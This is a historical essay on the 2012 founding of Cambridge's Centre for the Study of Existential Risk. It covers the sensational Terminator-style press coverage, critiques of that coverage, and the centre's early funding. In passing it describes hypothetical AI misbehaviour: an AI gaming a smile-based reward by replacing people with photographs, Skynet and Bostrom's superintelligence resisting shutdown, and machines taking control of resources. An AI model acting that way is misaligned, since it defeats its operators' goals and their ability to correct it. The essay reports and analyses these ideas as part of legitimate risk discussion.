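### How Tallinn's bad moments became a forecast

*The Register*, a British technology news site that often runs tabloid-style headlines, published its story on 26 November under a headline about Cambridge "boffins" fearing the "RISE of the MACHINES". The line below the headline, printed in quotation marks, was "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

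In the release, Price recalled Tallinn telling him that "in his pessimistic moments" he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. *The Register*'s article reported this fairly well, writing that Tallinn "sometimes feels" this way and that Price had passed the remark on. But the line under the headline stated as fact, in quotation marks, that "you" are more likely to die from "robots" than from cancer. Nobody had said this, and Tallinn had described only an occasional feeling about his own death.

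Others then based posts and articles on the headline. At three o'clock that afternoon, pctech (2012) started a thread titled *More likely to die from robots than cancer in the future* on a British internet forum. It named the "Skype Cofounder" as the source, presenting Tallinn as making a prediction. The Wooster wrote up *The Register*'s story for the games magazine *The Escapist* under the headline *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?* and answered "Probably Robots". This article also kept "sometimes feels" in the text. One reader weighed up the evidence and guessed cancer.

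Price dropped the qualification, as the headline writers had. When he told the story in the *New York Times* two months later, he didn't mention Tallinn's pessimistic moments and wrote that Tallinn thought his chance of dying in an AI accident was "as high as" his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. This is weaker than "more likely", but it presents the belief as a considered opinion rather than a passing mood. Price was the only witness quoted in any of these stories, so we can't tell which version is closer to what Tallinn said in the taxi.

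### Rewriting the release

Several trade sites did little more than put a new headline on the university's quotations. These headlines described the founders as fighting a risk that they wanted to study. Millman's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* consisted mostly of quotations from the release, but he also misspelled Jaan Tallinn's first name as "Jann", so he had probably seen the agency copy. TechRadar ran *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse*, with one of HAL's lines from *2001* as a sub-heading, and Complex ran *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012). In Canada, the Maclean's headline *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines* counted Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype, as a technophobe.

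*Complex* reported that Price had made his comments "in an interview yesterday with The Register". The comments it printed are in the university's release word for word. *The Register* had quoted the release, and *Complex* mistook that for an interview. This made it look as though Price was repeating the same remarks about gorillas to different newspapers.

Silicon UK's *Cambridge Centre To Study Prospect Of Robot Apocalypse* also distorted Price's gorilla example. It reported that advances in biotechnology and AI could force us to compete for resources "and ultimately war with machines". Silicon UK added the war, which reverses Price's point that no hostility is needed.

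### Sober coverage

Some journalists did none of this. In *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, published in *New Scientist* on 26 November, Coghlan (2012) reported that an initiative "wants to create a centre", gave the existing project its proper name and quoted Rees on threats that come from human activity. He listed "robots that escape our control" alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. New Atlas also used a plain headline, *Cambridge University team to assess the risk posed to humanity*, and CSER kept a similarly plain report of the proposal on its website.

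Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet* falls somewhere in between. The headline refers to the computer system that starts the war in the Terminator films, but the article quotes the centre's website at length, credits both the AP and the *Daily Mail*, and explains that the worry is about machines whose interests differ from ours, not machines that decide to annihilate us.

Rees made the case himself in an article for the *Guardian*'s website. *The Mancunion* quoted him as writing that new hazards could be so catastrophic "that even a tiny probability is disquieting", and that the recent financial crash was an example of the unlikely disasters people refuse to think about. His text concentrated on risks other than AI and contained no science fiction, but the Terminator appeared in the header above it.

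Broadcasters did much the same. When Brooke Gladstone interviewed Rees for American public radio, her programme opened with a clip from *The Terminator* (WNYC Studios). The columnist behind net.wars (2012) joined a half-hour discussion on the Voice of Russia that week and found that the subject was killer robots, although she considered synthetic biology a much more immediate danger. She reported that the discussion was good and ranged from consciousness to the automated trading behind the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Almost everyone agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to put a date on dangerous machine intelligence.

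### Counting the Terminators

The only count from the time comes from LessWrong, the internet forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) was a post there with links to what its writer called "a small selection" of two days' coverage. The selection included the BBC, *The Register*, *Business Insider*, *New Scientist* and the "Cambridge University vs. Skynet" article. A commenter went through all 16 stories and counted the film references:

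- 8 of the 16 had a picture from the Terminator films.
- 11 of the 16 mentioned the Terminator in the text.
- 1 of the 16, the *New Scientist* story, had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

The figures overlap. Eight and eleven make nineteen, but at most fifteen stories can have had the picture, the mention or both, so at least four had both. The commenter also noted that some had the picture without the mention, so at least twelve of the sixteen used the Terminator somehow, and no more than three relied on HAL alone.

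That last number is a reason not to take the sample as typical. Hui's AP story mentions HAL and never the Terminator, and at least four news organisations in three countries ran it nearly unchanged. A *Boston Globe* reader could have learned about the centre without encountering the Terminator. A reprint without a Terminator picture would have counted as a HAL story, so at most three of the sixteen can have been plain AP reprints. The post's writer picked the links by hand, in a hurry, and seems to have picked more from technology sites than from newspapers that simply printed the agency's text.

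The sixteen stories were also not independent, because other writers imitated the BBC, *The Register* and the *Daily Mail*, and a writer who rewrites the BBC's article is likely to keep its Terminator reference. The count didn't measure tone either. Rees's *Guardian* article, included because of its header, counted the same as an article that was one long joke. To find out whether Cambridge's involvement made the coverage more or less serious, the commenter would have needed a similar count of earlier stories about AI risk, or of stories about Oxford's FHI, and nobody on the forum made one.

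Still, even if the sample was lopsided, at least twelve out of sixteen is a lot for a film the university had not mentioned.

According to the same post, Google News, which groups stories on the same subject, listed 119 sources for this one. The sixteen stories were about 13 per cent of that total. The 119 would include every paper that reprinted the AP story, so the figure shows roughly how far the story spread, not how many reporters worked on it.

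### A "media splash"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at FHI and later CSER's executive director, explained the sudden attention in a LessWrong discussion. He wrote that CSER had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" campaign over the previous week, a "media splash" that he believed was now finished. He said he was not officially involved with CSER but was in contact with its people, so he was well placed to know. As a friendly colleague, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how calculated the publicity was.

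The pattern of coverage fits his account. According to the LessWrong post, Cambridge had already made the project public in April, but the post's writer had not heard of it until the November stories appeared. Within a few days that month, Cambridge issued a press release with a professional photograph of the three founders, Price commented to at least one news agency on the day of publication, and Rees wrote an article for the *Guardian* and gave interviews to other outlets. Rees's article at least needed planning, and publicity served the founders' aim of making the subject respectable, though a busy university press office might produce some of this for any striking announcement.

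Nothing suggests that they planned the references to the Terminator. *The Sunday Times* also ran an article by Bryan Appleyard, and FHI was unimpressed with his work. A campaign like this can determine when newspapers cover a subject and, to some extent, whom they quote, but not which picture or headline they use.

It also meant that the publicity came before the centre was operating. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that CSER had not published anything because it didn't yet exist "in a practical sense". It had no employees and was still raising its first funds. He didn't think the publicity had been a mistake, though. FHI intended to work with the new centre where it could, and he wrote of the phrase "existential risk" that "even the term getting out there is a positive".

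## Why did the Terminator dominate the coverage, and did it matter?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was pleased that the phrase "existential risk" had reached the newspapers, but his FHI colleague Anders Sandberg was more bothered by the red-eyed robots that came with it. Sandberg collected the headlines in a Practical Ethics post, where he tried to explain why reporters had used the Terminator and why he thought it did harm.

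### The silliness heuristic

Sandberg asked his readers to imagine that a large asteroid might hit the Earth and that experts gave very different odds. Most people would pay astronomers to find out more, because the answer would let everyone relax or start preparing. His second example was a request for money to study the global risk from demon summoning, which almost nobody would fund. Sandberg suspected that many people put dangerous AI in the same category as demons, and that most of them had never checked whether it belonged there.

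He called this shortcut the silliness heuristic. People judge a claim by its surface features and, if it looks silly, ignore it or joke about it. He distinguished four kinds of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it seems obviously wrong, absurd or wildly improbable, or if it lacks credible experts. It is practically silly if believing it would make no difference to the listener. It is socially silly if people associate it with low-status groups or ideas, so that anyone who takes it seriously risks looking foolish. It is politically silly if discussing it seems harmful to the community, if it has few supporters, or if it violates something people hold sacred.

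A reader asked whether this was just the "absurdity heuristic" under another name. Sandberg replied that absurdity mainly covers the epistemic kind. The difference matters for Cambridge because a professor's title can make up for low status and a shortage of credible experts, but it can't give newspaper readers anything to do about superintelligent machines.

Sandberg also thought that things can seem silly by association. A reader who sees a research project pictured beside a film robot may dismiss the project without disagreeing with anything its founders said.

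He admitted that the heuristic filters out a lot of nonsense, but objected that it depends on past experience, and nobody has experience of an unprecedented technology. He thought AI differed from demons because experts really did disagree about AI, though he also saw reasons to doubt those experts. Expert disagreement is a low bar, but he was asking only for an investigation. He wanted people to decide how much effort to put into checking a claim by asking how probable it is, how much it would matter if true, and how much work the answer would save later.

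In the comments he looked for a level below which a risk is too small to bother with. With about 7 billion people alive, a danger with less than a 1 in 7 billion chance per year of killing everyone would cause, on average, less than one death a year. But showing that a risk is that small is very hard. If each argument against it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, three independent arguments still leave a 1 in a billion chance that all are wrong, so you would need a fourth. Few arguments about future technology are that reliable. Price's limit of one in 10 million has the same weakness.

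### Why it was the Terminator

Sandberg described the press coverage as a cycle with four steps. Reporters look for striking contrasts, such as "staid old Cambridge" studying wild future threats, and a story can seem silly as long as it isn't dull. Editors then illustrate it with images everyone already knows, so if the Terminator is the main image of automation gone wrong, they will use it even when the researchers have explained that the threat is different. Other outlets copy the story, each distorting it a little more. The public, including journalists, forms its idea of the subject from these images, and the cycle starts again.

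The copying is easy to see in how other sites rewrote the BBC's report. The founders wanted Cambridge's name to make the subject respectable, but if Sandberg is right that journalists look for contrasts, the name also helped make the story funny, because an obscure institute worrying about robots would have offered no contrast.

CFI later worked on the same question with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, whose report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* added some economic reasons. News outlets that need advertising income rely on a small stock of familiar, sensational headlines and images that they can use quickly. Film producers are just as cautious and fund films that resemble earlier successes, so the Terminator series had been shaping the public's idea of AI since 1984. Films also need conflict and characters with bodies. An editor in a hurry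 in 2012 could easily find a picture of a metal skeleton with a gun, but would have struggled to find one of a program with a badly chosen goal.

Sandberg considered four ways for a researcher to respond. One is to be boring. Nobody will misrepresent a project on "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but the public, officials and funding bodies won't care about its results either. Another is to talk only to important people, but education and status don't protect anyone from the heuristic, and important people often worry more than others about looking foolish. A third is to play down whatever sounds radical, which means avoiding the unexpected results that high-impact research ought to aim for. Sandberg predicted that researchers who did this would soon try to silence colleagues who mentioned the radical parts, or claim that those colleagues weren't doing proper research.

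Sandberg thought the best method was probably to build up slowly, with the researcher showing good judgement on ordinary questions and leading people from one sensible proposition to the next. This doesn't fit into a sound bite, and he warned that it might take a lifetime. CSER's founders did roughly the opposite in November 2012, when they sought publicity before they had any research to show. Price's *New York Times* essay was closer to Sandberg's method, since it started from the modest point that human intelligence is an accident of biology.

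### How far did Cambridge invite it?

The university's writer had mentioned Good's work for Kubrick on *2001*. The caption "Light cycles" suggests that the picture came from *Tron*, but the university didn't name the film or give a source for the picture, though it credited the portrait of the founders to a photographer. Price warned of a "Pandora's box" moment, which *The Register* turned into "Pandora's Unboxing" in its headline.

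Cambridge did invite comparisons with fiction, but the film it suggested, *2001*, was a better choice than *The Terminator*, which most of the technology sites used. The Associated Press kept to HAL, the computer in *2001*. HAL has no robot body and doesn't hate people. It turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. That is fairly close to what worried Price.

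Later publicity from the university is harder to excuse. *We ask the experts*, an undated University of Cambridge feature from when CSER was still "an early stage initiative", had the headline "Will robots take over the world?" Rees and the two other people who answered were all more sober than the question. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer, thought it would be "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within 50 years. Rees said that robots should remain "idiot savants" that calculate better than people but can't outwit them. He also worried that computer networks might come to behave like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare, which is close to Skynet, the military computer network that starts the war in the Terminator films. Rees sometimes told students that first-rate science fiction was better reading than second-rate science.

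Cambridge's fundraisers used robots too. They wrote their campaign as a letter that began "Dear World" and ended "Yours, Cambridge", and a poster in the same style showed CSER's founders with the words "Dear Robots, can we be friends?" The joke is gentler than the *Daily Mail*'s but depends on the same association. It also suggests that the danger lies in whether robots like us, whereas Price had said that the machines to fear would not be malicious. The poster came too late to have influenced the 2012 headlines, but it would be hard for the university to complain about reporters using robots to sell newspapers when its own fundraisers used them.

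### The professor and the programmers

*The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an entertaining open letter in The Hooded Utilitarian, attacked the centre. The writer, an English professor who studies superheroes, was delighted that a philosopher, a cosmologist and a founder of Skype were "willing to look sillier than me" by taking seriously the robot holocaust in James Cameron's *The Terminator*.

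This is a pure example of Sandberg's social silliness, since the joke is about who looks foolish. But a film about a danger doesn't make the danger less likely, and the professor didn't claim that it did. The letter's writer accepted that the technologies might be as harmful as the centre feared.

The professor's main objection was to talking about technology as if it were a species. Writers on the centre's reading page wondered whether future machines would be our "descendants or our conquerors" and how we could coexist with "them". The professor had seen the same idea in H. G. Wells's 1891 warning that some humble creature might rise up and sweep humanity away, and in the fear of "a race of devils" in *Frankenstein*. In the nineteenth century, such fears went with ideas about racial purity and selective breeding. The professor thought that anyone who described AI as a rival race was likely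 to get the future wrong.

Part of the answer is that the letter treats the works on a reading list as if one author had written them. Some of the quoted passages are about people merging with machines through brain implants, which was not the main worry in Price's case for the centre. His argument also doesn't depend on the idea of species. The problem with the computer that runs the furniture factory is that it has the wrong goal, even though it belongs to no race and has no descendants to favour.

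Still, Price asked people to imagine competing for resources "with the dominant species". He meant that gorillas suffer without anyone hating them, but a reader could easily picture a war between two tribes, as in the Terminator films. Similarly, Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots, said in Cambridge's feature that our fear of robots arguably reflects our fear of one another more than it reflects the machines.

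The Slashdot readers who wanted AI off the list of four threats had a more practical complaint, that it didn't exist. Someone answered that there had been no nuclear war yet either, and someone else brought up the atomic bombings of 1945. Another commenter made a better version of the objection, arguing that the list was about threats to civilisation as a whole, so an AI would have to cut off human control completely, not just do damage, to qualify. Another suggested keeping computers physically disconnected from nuclear weapons and having a person push the final button, and someone replied that it takes only one foolish human to connect them.

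Slashdot quoted two sentences from the newspaper that included "terminator studies" and "robots" but nothing about the intelligence explosion, which was the founders' answer to the point about control. Much of the Slashdot thread is about armed drones, which the university's release did not mention.

Yet one commenter told a story that Price could have used himself. Two AI researchers disagree about how to make an AI friendly. One would reward it whenever it sees people smile. The other says it would then get rid of the people and keep photographs of them, since the smiles in photographs are more consistent. The first objects that a clever machine can surely tell a person from a photo. The second agrees, but replies that the first never told it the difference was important. At least one reader therefore understood, despite the headline, that an AI could be dangerous without malice, though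 this commenter seems to have known that already.

### Is AI risk like the Terminator?

Many people who worry about AI risk hate the comparison to the Terminator. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in March 2021 that science fiction had damaged the work, because people imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and find the idea ridiculous.

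On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called skluug, who disclaimed any expertise, collected these remarks and disagreed with them. In the first two films, Skynet fights people because its operators panic and try to switch it off and it comes to see all humans as a threat, not because it hates them. People who worry about AI also expect a machine to remove whatever gets in the way of its goals, including people who might unplug it. The time travel is unrealistic, but people who ask whether AI risk is like the Terminator aren't asking about that. Skluug thought the real danger might be "worse than Terminator", since humans in the films can fight the machines on fairly equal terms.

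Denying the resemblance could also backfire. People find the film silly largely because a machine tries to exterminate humanity. If a researcher says the real problem is nothing like that, then describes a machine that exterminates humanity, listeners will think they have misunderstood or that the researcher is hiding something. Skluug wanted to use the film as a starting point and gave the example of asteroids, where the philosopher Toby Ord thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for preparedness.

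Skluug is right about the plot, but this defence of Skynet doesn't apply to the pictures. Newspapers printed the robot, in which people see a body, a weapon and an enemy. Even Skynet differs from the danger that Price described in 2012. Skynet kills people because they threaten it, whereas gorillas are dying out even though they threaten hardly anybody. Someone who fears Skynet would keep computers away from weapons, but that would do little to stop a factory controller from taking over resources people need.

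The asteroid example is also weaker than it looks. Astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter a few years before the films came out, so the films dramatised something people had seen on the news. Nothing comparable had happened with AI by 2012. A film can get people's attention, but someone then has to explain the real problem. *Dice* did that beneath its "Skynet" headline, but many other sites only made the joke.

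### Was the news really so frightening?

Sandberg offered no measurements, and researchers who have since measured the tone of AI news have mostly found it positive. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the belief that negative coverage, with its Terminator pictures, is to blame for public concern about AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and thought it might discourage AI scientists from talking to journalists. They used Google's software to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence that coverage was negative.

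Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, most of them British, and classed 78 as positive and 4 as negative. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* described a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60 per cent of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

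These findings are a reply to engineers who think the press is against them, but not really to Sandberg, who was complaining about how reporters treat AI risk. Most AI news has nothing to do with risk. Software that analyses only the words also misses a photograph of a metal skull, and it might well score a jolly article about boffins and killer robots as positive. The results would even fit his theory quite well if newspapers were reporting AI products as news and AI risk as comedy.

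Newer studies found more negative coverage, but the Terminator may have little to do with it. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines around the world in which most were neutral, but more were negative than positive. In *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 American articles, liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, mainly because they worried that it would magnify social biases. Coverage became more negative after George Floyd's death.

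*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 British adults' views of AI, carried out for CFI and the BBC. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots and only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*, numbers the researchers thought too small to support any conclusion.

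The researchers also asked about an "uprising", but the statement people read was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions neither robots nor revolt. Price would have agreed with it. Some 44 per cent had come across the idea, 45 per cent were concerned about it and 7 per cent were excited. More people, 51 per cent, were concerned about becoming over-reliant on machines that replace humans in jobs and relationships. Thirty per cent thought computers becoming more powerful than us was likely and 16 per cent thought it unlikely, so whatever effect the pictures had, the public had not dismissed the idea. The survey doesn't show whether the films increased or reduced concern.

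### Cambridge starts studying the stories

When Cambridge announced CFI, a news report that survives as Lifeboat Foundation's *Cambridge University launches £10 million AI research centre* stated in its headline that the aim was to "move away from science fiction", but its opening paragraphs mentioned Doctor Who and HAL. CFI later employed people who took science fiction very seriously.

From May 2017 to May 2018, CFI and the Royal Society held four workshops on stories about AI, with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists, officials and others. Sarah Dillon, a project leader, said in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that science fiction was a huge collection of thought experiments about AI, which researchers should treat as an important dataset. The centre that the open letter mocked had urged people to "stop treating intelligent machines as the stuff of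 science fiction". Dillon agreed that people should take the questions seriously, but thought science fiction could help.

CFI and the Royal Society published their findings in December 2018. They called the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British news outlets in discussions of AI safety. In Japan, the usual figure was Doraemon, a podgy, friendly robot cat. CFI and the Royal Society warned that false fears could distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and could lead governments to over-regulate or people to reject useful systems.

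Sandberg had feared nearly the opposite, that the Terminator made people laugh at a risk they should investigate. CFI and the Royal Society thought it made people take an implausible risk too seriously. Both could be true of different readers, but calmer coverage would not fix both problems. There was also little evidence for either effect. The Royal Society's account came from workshop discussions, and it called for a proper study of ten years of coverage, comparing tabloids with broadsheets, because the existing work it identified covered only the *New York Times*.

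They thought trying to control public stories was neither achievable nor desirable, and that researchers could use a familiar film as a hook and then explain what was wrong with it, which is close to skluug's advice. Beth Singler, who worked on the project, released a set of short documentaries about AI called *Rise of the Machines*, which is also the subtitle of the third Terminator film. CFI then started a second project on stories from other parts of the world, which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal wrote about in their book *Imagining AI*. Cave discussed the book on the podcast The Good Robot.

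The work got some attention from politicians. CFI sent evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in December 2017, and a slide in Craig, Dihal and colleagues' *Global AI Narratives* quotes the committee as calling the centre an "excellent" example of collaboration between disciplines. The work had less effect on headlines. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release made AI risk front-page news, one headline warned that humans could go extinct when evil robots "Rise Up Like the Terminator!" Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* later quoted it as an example of how absurd the coverage had become.

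## What stood behind the announcement between 2012 and 2015?

When the Terminator headlines about CSER appeared in November 2012, the centre had a website, three founders with other jobs and some famous supporters. It had no premises, employees or long-term funding. The University of Cambridge later gave that month as CSER's founding date, but nine months after the press release Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the founders were only then able to make it official. CSER's first postdoctoral researcher arrived almost three years after the headlines.

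### A borrowed manager and a rejected bid

CSER was meant to lend Cambridge's standing to a neglected subject, but it had little in place when Ó hÉigeartaigh began running it, and it relied on small groups that already worked on the subject. Jaan Tallinn had given seed money for lectures, workshops, publicity and writing grant applications. Part of the gift paid for some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI in Oxford, where he still worked, so that he could act as CSER's manager. The Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an interdisciplinary Cambridge institute, gave CSER a home. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked MIRI for its advice and for offering some of its volunteers.

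One reader of the update found it strange that the organisers couldn't pay for the project themselves, and thought that the most notable work on existential risk, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had needed no visible funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the Oxford Martin School had funded Bostrom, and that Tallinn was already supporting MIRI, FHI and others as well as CSER. He added that an organisation probably looks more reputable when respected academic funders pay for it than when its own founders do.

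The founders therefore sought funding from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research. Price had contacted FHI after the November announcement, and by January 2013 the two groups had submitted a joint application called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom put their names to it, along with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and obligations to future generations. The grant would have paid for a five-year programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to start hiring a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded.

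The European bid got through the first two rounds and failed in the last. CSER announced that it had been "highly ranked". The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, also turned down an application in 2013 after ranking it highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed, because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline.

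The rejections fit the problem Price had complained about, in which respectable institutions avoid a subject because respectable institutions avoid it, but they are weak evidence of it. Competitions of this kind turn away plenty of good applications, and a centre without staff or publications would be a risk in any field. In August 2015 the ERC gave Bostrom €2 million to study how people should prepare for speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). He wanted a better alternative to the "precautionary principle", roughly the rule that nobody should do something that might be very harmful until there is good reason to think it safe. So the ERC had no objection to the subject as such, though the question it funded was narrower and came from a man whose institute was ten years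 old.

In the meantime, private donors Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz kept CSER going by paying for another year of workshops, publicity and grant-writing. Wage worked in finance and gave to the causes his research suggested were most important, and Elenowitz ran an angel investment fund in New York.

### "Superheroes" in September 2013

The advisory board grew much faster than the budget. By the summer of 2013 it included Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Hawking's name soon affected press coverage.

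On 12 September 2013 Rees spoke at the British Science Festival in Newcastle. The Conversation published the transcript as *Astronomer Royal on science, environment and the future*. He said that some people in Cambridge "plan" to start a research programme with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere to compile a fuller register of existential risks and work out how to become more resilient against the credible ones. *The Human Race Can Be Wiped Out*, a report of the speech, gave examples such as extreme weather, fast-spreading pandemics, and food shortages caused by war or sabotage.

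*Killer robots and crippling cyber attacks* (2013), another report, which survives as a blog repost, promised to explain how the world would end "according to super brains such as Stephen Hawking". It described the group as "an improbable group of superheroes" who had already got together to save humanity from itself. The Independent called them Stephen Hawking's team in its headline and joked about the absence of Bruce Willis, who saves the Earth from an asteroid in *Armageddon*, but the article correctly said that Rees was leading the initiative and that Tallinn had supplied the first money.

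As in 2012, reporters described a planned institution as if it already existed. This time the headlines focused on Hawking, although he was an adviser who had lent his name and Rees gave the speech.

### The first lecture

CSER's first public event took place on 26 February 2014, fifteen months after the announcement. Tallinn, Price and Rees spoke in Lady Mitchell Hall under the title "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century". CSER (2014) counted more than 300 students, professors and members of the public in the audience. Two Cambridge student groups co-hosted the event: 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its members, including Wage, had followed CSER since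 the launch.

The South China Morning Post covered the lecture the following month in Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. She began with supercomputers that destroy their creators and a man-made virus that wipes out life on Earth. She admitted that these sounded like Hollywood plots, then reported the founders' view that they deserved serious study. She kept the film comparison to two sentences and didn't make the founders look silly.

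Whitehead also counted 26 scientists on the advisory list and called their calibre "testament to how seriously the issue is being taken", a response the founders must have hoped for when they chose their advisers. She was only partly right, because joining an advisory board takes little time and doesn't commit anyone to a view about how likely a disaster is. Still, a distinguished scientist who thought the whole thing ridiculous would probably have refused.

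She was less careful with Rees's book, which she knew by its American title, *Our Final Hour*. She introduced it as being about the human race's chance of surviving the century, then gave his figure of up to 50:50 for the end of civilisation, which a great many people could survive.

For the rest of 2014 CSER mostly did routine academic work. It held a workshop in Berlin on extreme technological risks, and CSaP credits the Foreign Office's science network with helping CSER reach German officials and researchers. In return, the Foreign Office invited CSER's academics to an event on managing risk in biotechnology. These activities received almost no press coverage.

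### How AI risk got into the news

Meanwhile AI risk was becoming a news story without any new announcement from Cambridge.

In May 2014 Hawking published an article in the *Independent* with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and two physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They used the film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer, to argue that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake. They complained that few people did serious research on the question outside a handful of non-profit institutes, and named CSER as one of them, though it wouldn't have a postdoctoral researcher for another sixteen months.

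Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would be very hard to control, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. He concluded that researchers should solve the control problem before anyone builds such a machine. In August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that people working on AI were "summoning the demon", which Anders Sandberg had used in 2012 as his example of a risk that nobody would pay to study.

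Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when the BBC interviewed him about the new software he used to communicate. Asked about AI, he said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

The following month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity Tallinn had co-founded with Tegmark and others, brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at the conference in Puerto Rico. The resulting open letter was much milder than the warnings. It called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial and did not mention extinction, which made it easy for AI researchers to sign. Musk then gave $10 million for such research.

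Many of the people in this story had some tie to CSER:

- **Hawking** had been an adviser since 2013.
- **Tegmark and Musk** were advisers by September 2014, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots*.
- **Russell** appears as an adviser in a later interview that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave to the journalist Richard Sergay.
- **Bostrom** had applied to the ERC with CSER's founders.
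- **Tallinn** helped to found both CSER and FLI.
- **Rees** gave a talk on catastrophic risks at Harvard in November 2014, which FLI advertised.

CSER as an organisation also helped with the Puerto Rico conference, but it doesn't deserve credit for everything its advisers said. Hawking could get on the BBC without CSER's backing, and the book Musk praised was written in Oxford. The list mostly shows that few prominent people were talking about AI risk and that they knew one another.

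Journalists who wanted to see research in progress still went to Oxford. *Apocalypse soon* (McBain, 2014), about the "scientists, philosophers and tech billionaires" who wanted people to think seriously about extinction, opens at FHI, with men sketching graphs on whiteboards covered in algebra. CSER put the article on its own website.

### The first grants and the first researchers

CSER began recruiting on 22 March 2015, when it advertised up to four postdoctoral posts on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER, 2015). It had projects ready on the ethics of such risks, spotting new ones early and responsible innovation, but also invited applicants to propose their own.

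A LessWrong reader called leplen asked, politely, what the centre was. The three senior academics named in the advertisement were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography. Leplen couldn't tell which university department covers "All the things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die", which journals the new researchers would publish in, who would supervise anyone outside those three fields, or what jobs the researchers would get two years later.

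These questions bore directly on the founders' plan, since Tallinn thought that academics wouldn't bet their careers on a field without money and a reputation. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh posted a reply from Price, who expected most of the researchers to publish in the journals of their home disciplines and go on to careers there, which would spread interest in existential risk to those disciplines. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that there would be "some trial and error", and that being unable to support someone properly might be a reason not to hire them. He proposed sharing supervision with specialists elsewhere. CSER had already planned this for a geoengineering researcher, who would have spent part of his time with a climate group in Germany, but the funder had rejected the proposal. Leplen found the answers reassuring.

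CSER appointed three people from this round. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory, came from Columbia University that autumn. Bonnie Wintle, who was due to arrive in February 2016, would look for emerging risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh had by then left FHI to become CSER's full-time executive director, and CSER was paying for half of Price's time.

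Money from three sources arrived in 2015. On 1 July, Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million from the charity FLI for FHI and CSER to share. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, and supported a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The grant was useful but hardly the outside endorsement that Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted in 2013, because Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and Musk was on CSER's list of advisers.

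The Templeton World Charity Foundation had no recorded connection of this kind with the founders. It awarded CSER $2,744,668 over three years from 1 October 2015, a little over $900,000 a year, with Price as director. The summary in the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* warns that some new technologies might put the power to do catastrophic harm in very few hands, and that AI might take it "out of our hands altogether". It adds that such risks are hard to assess because they have received little serious scientific attention, as Price had argued in 2012.

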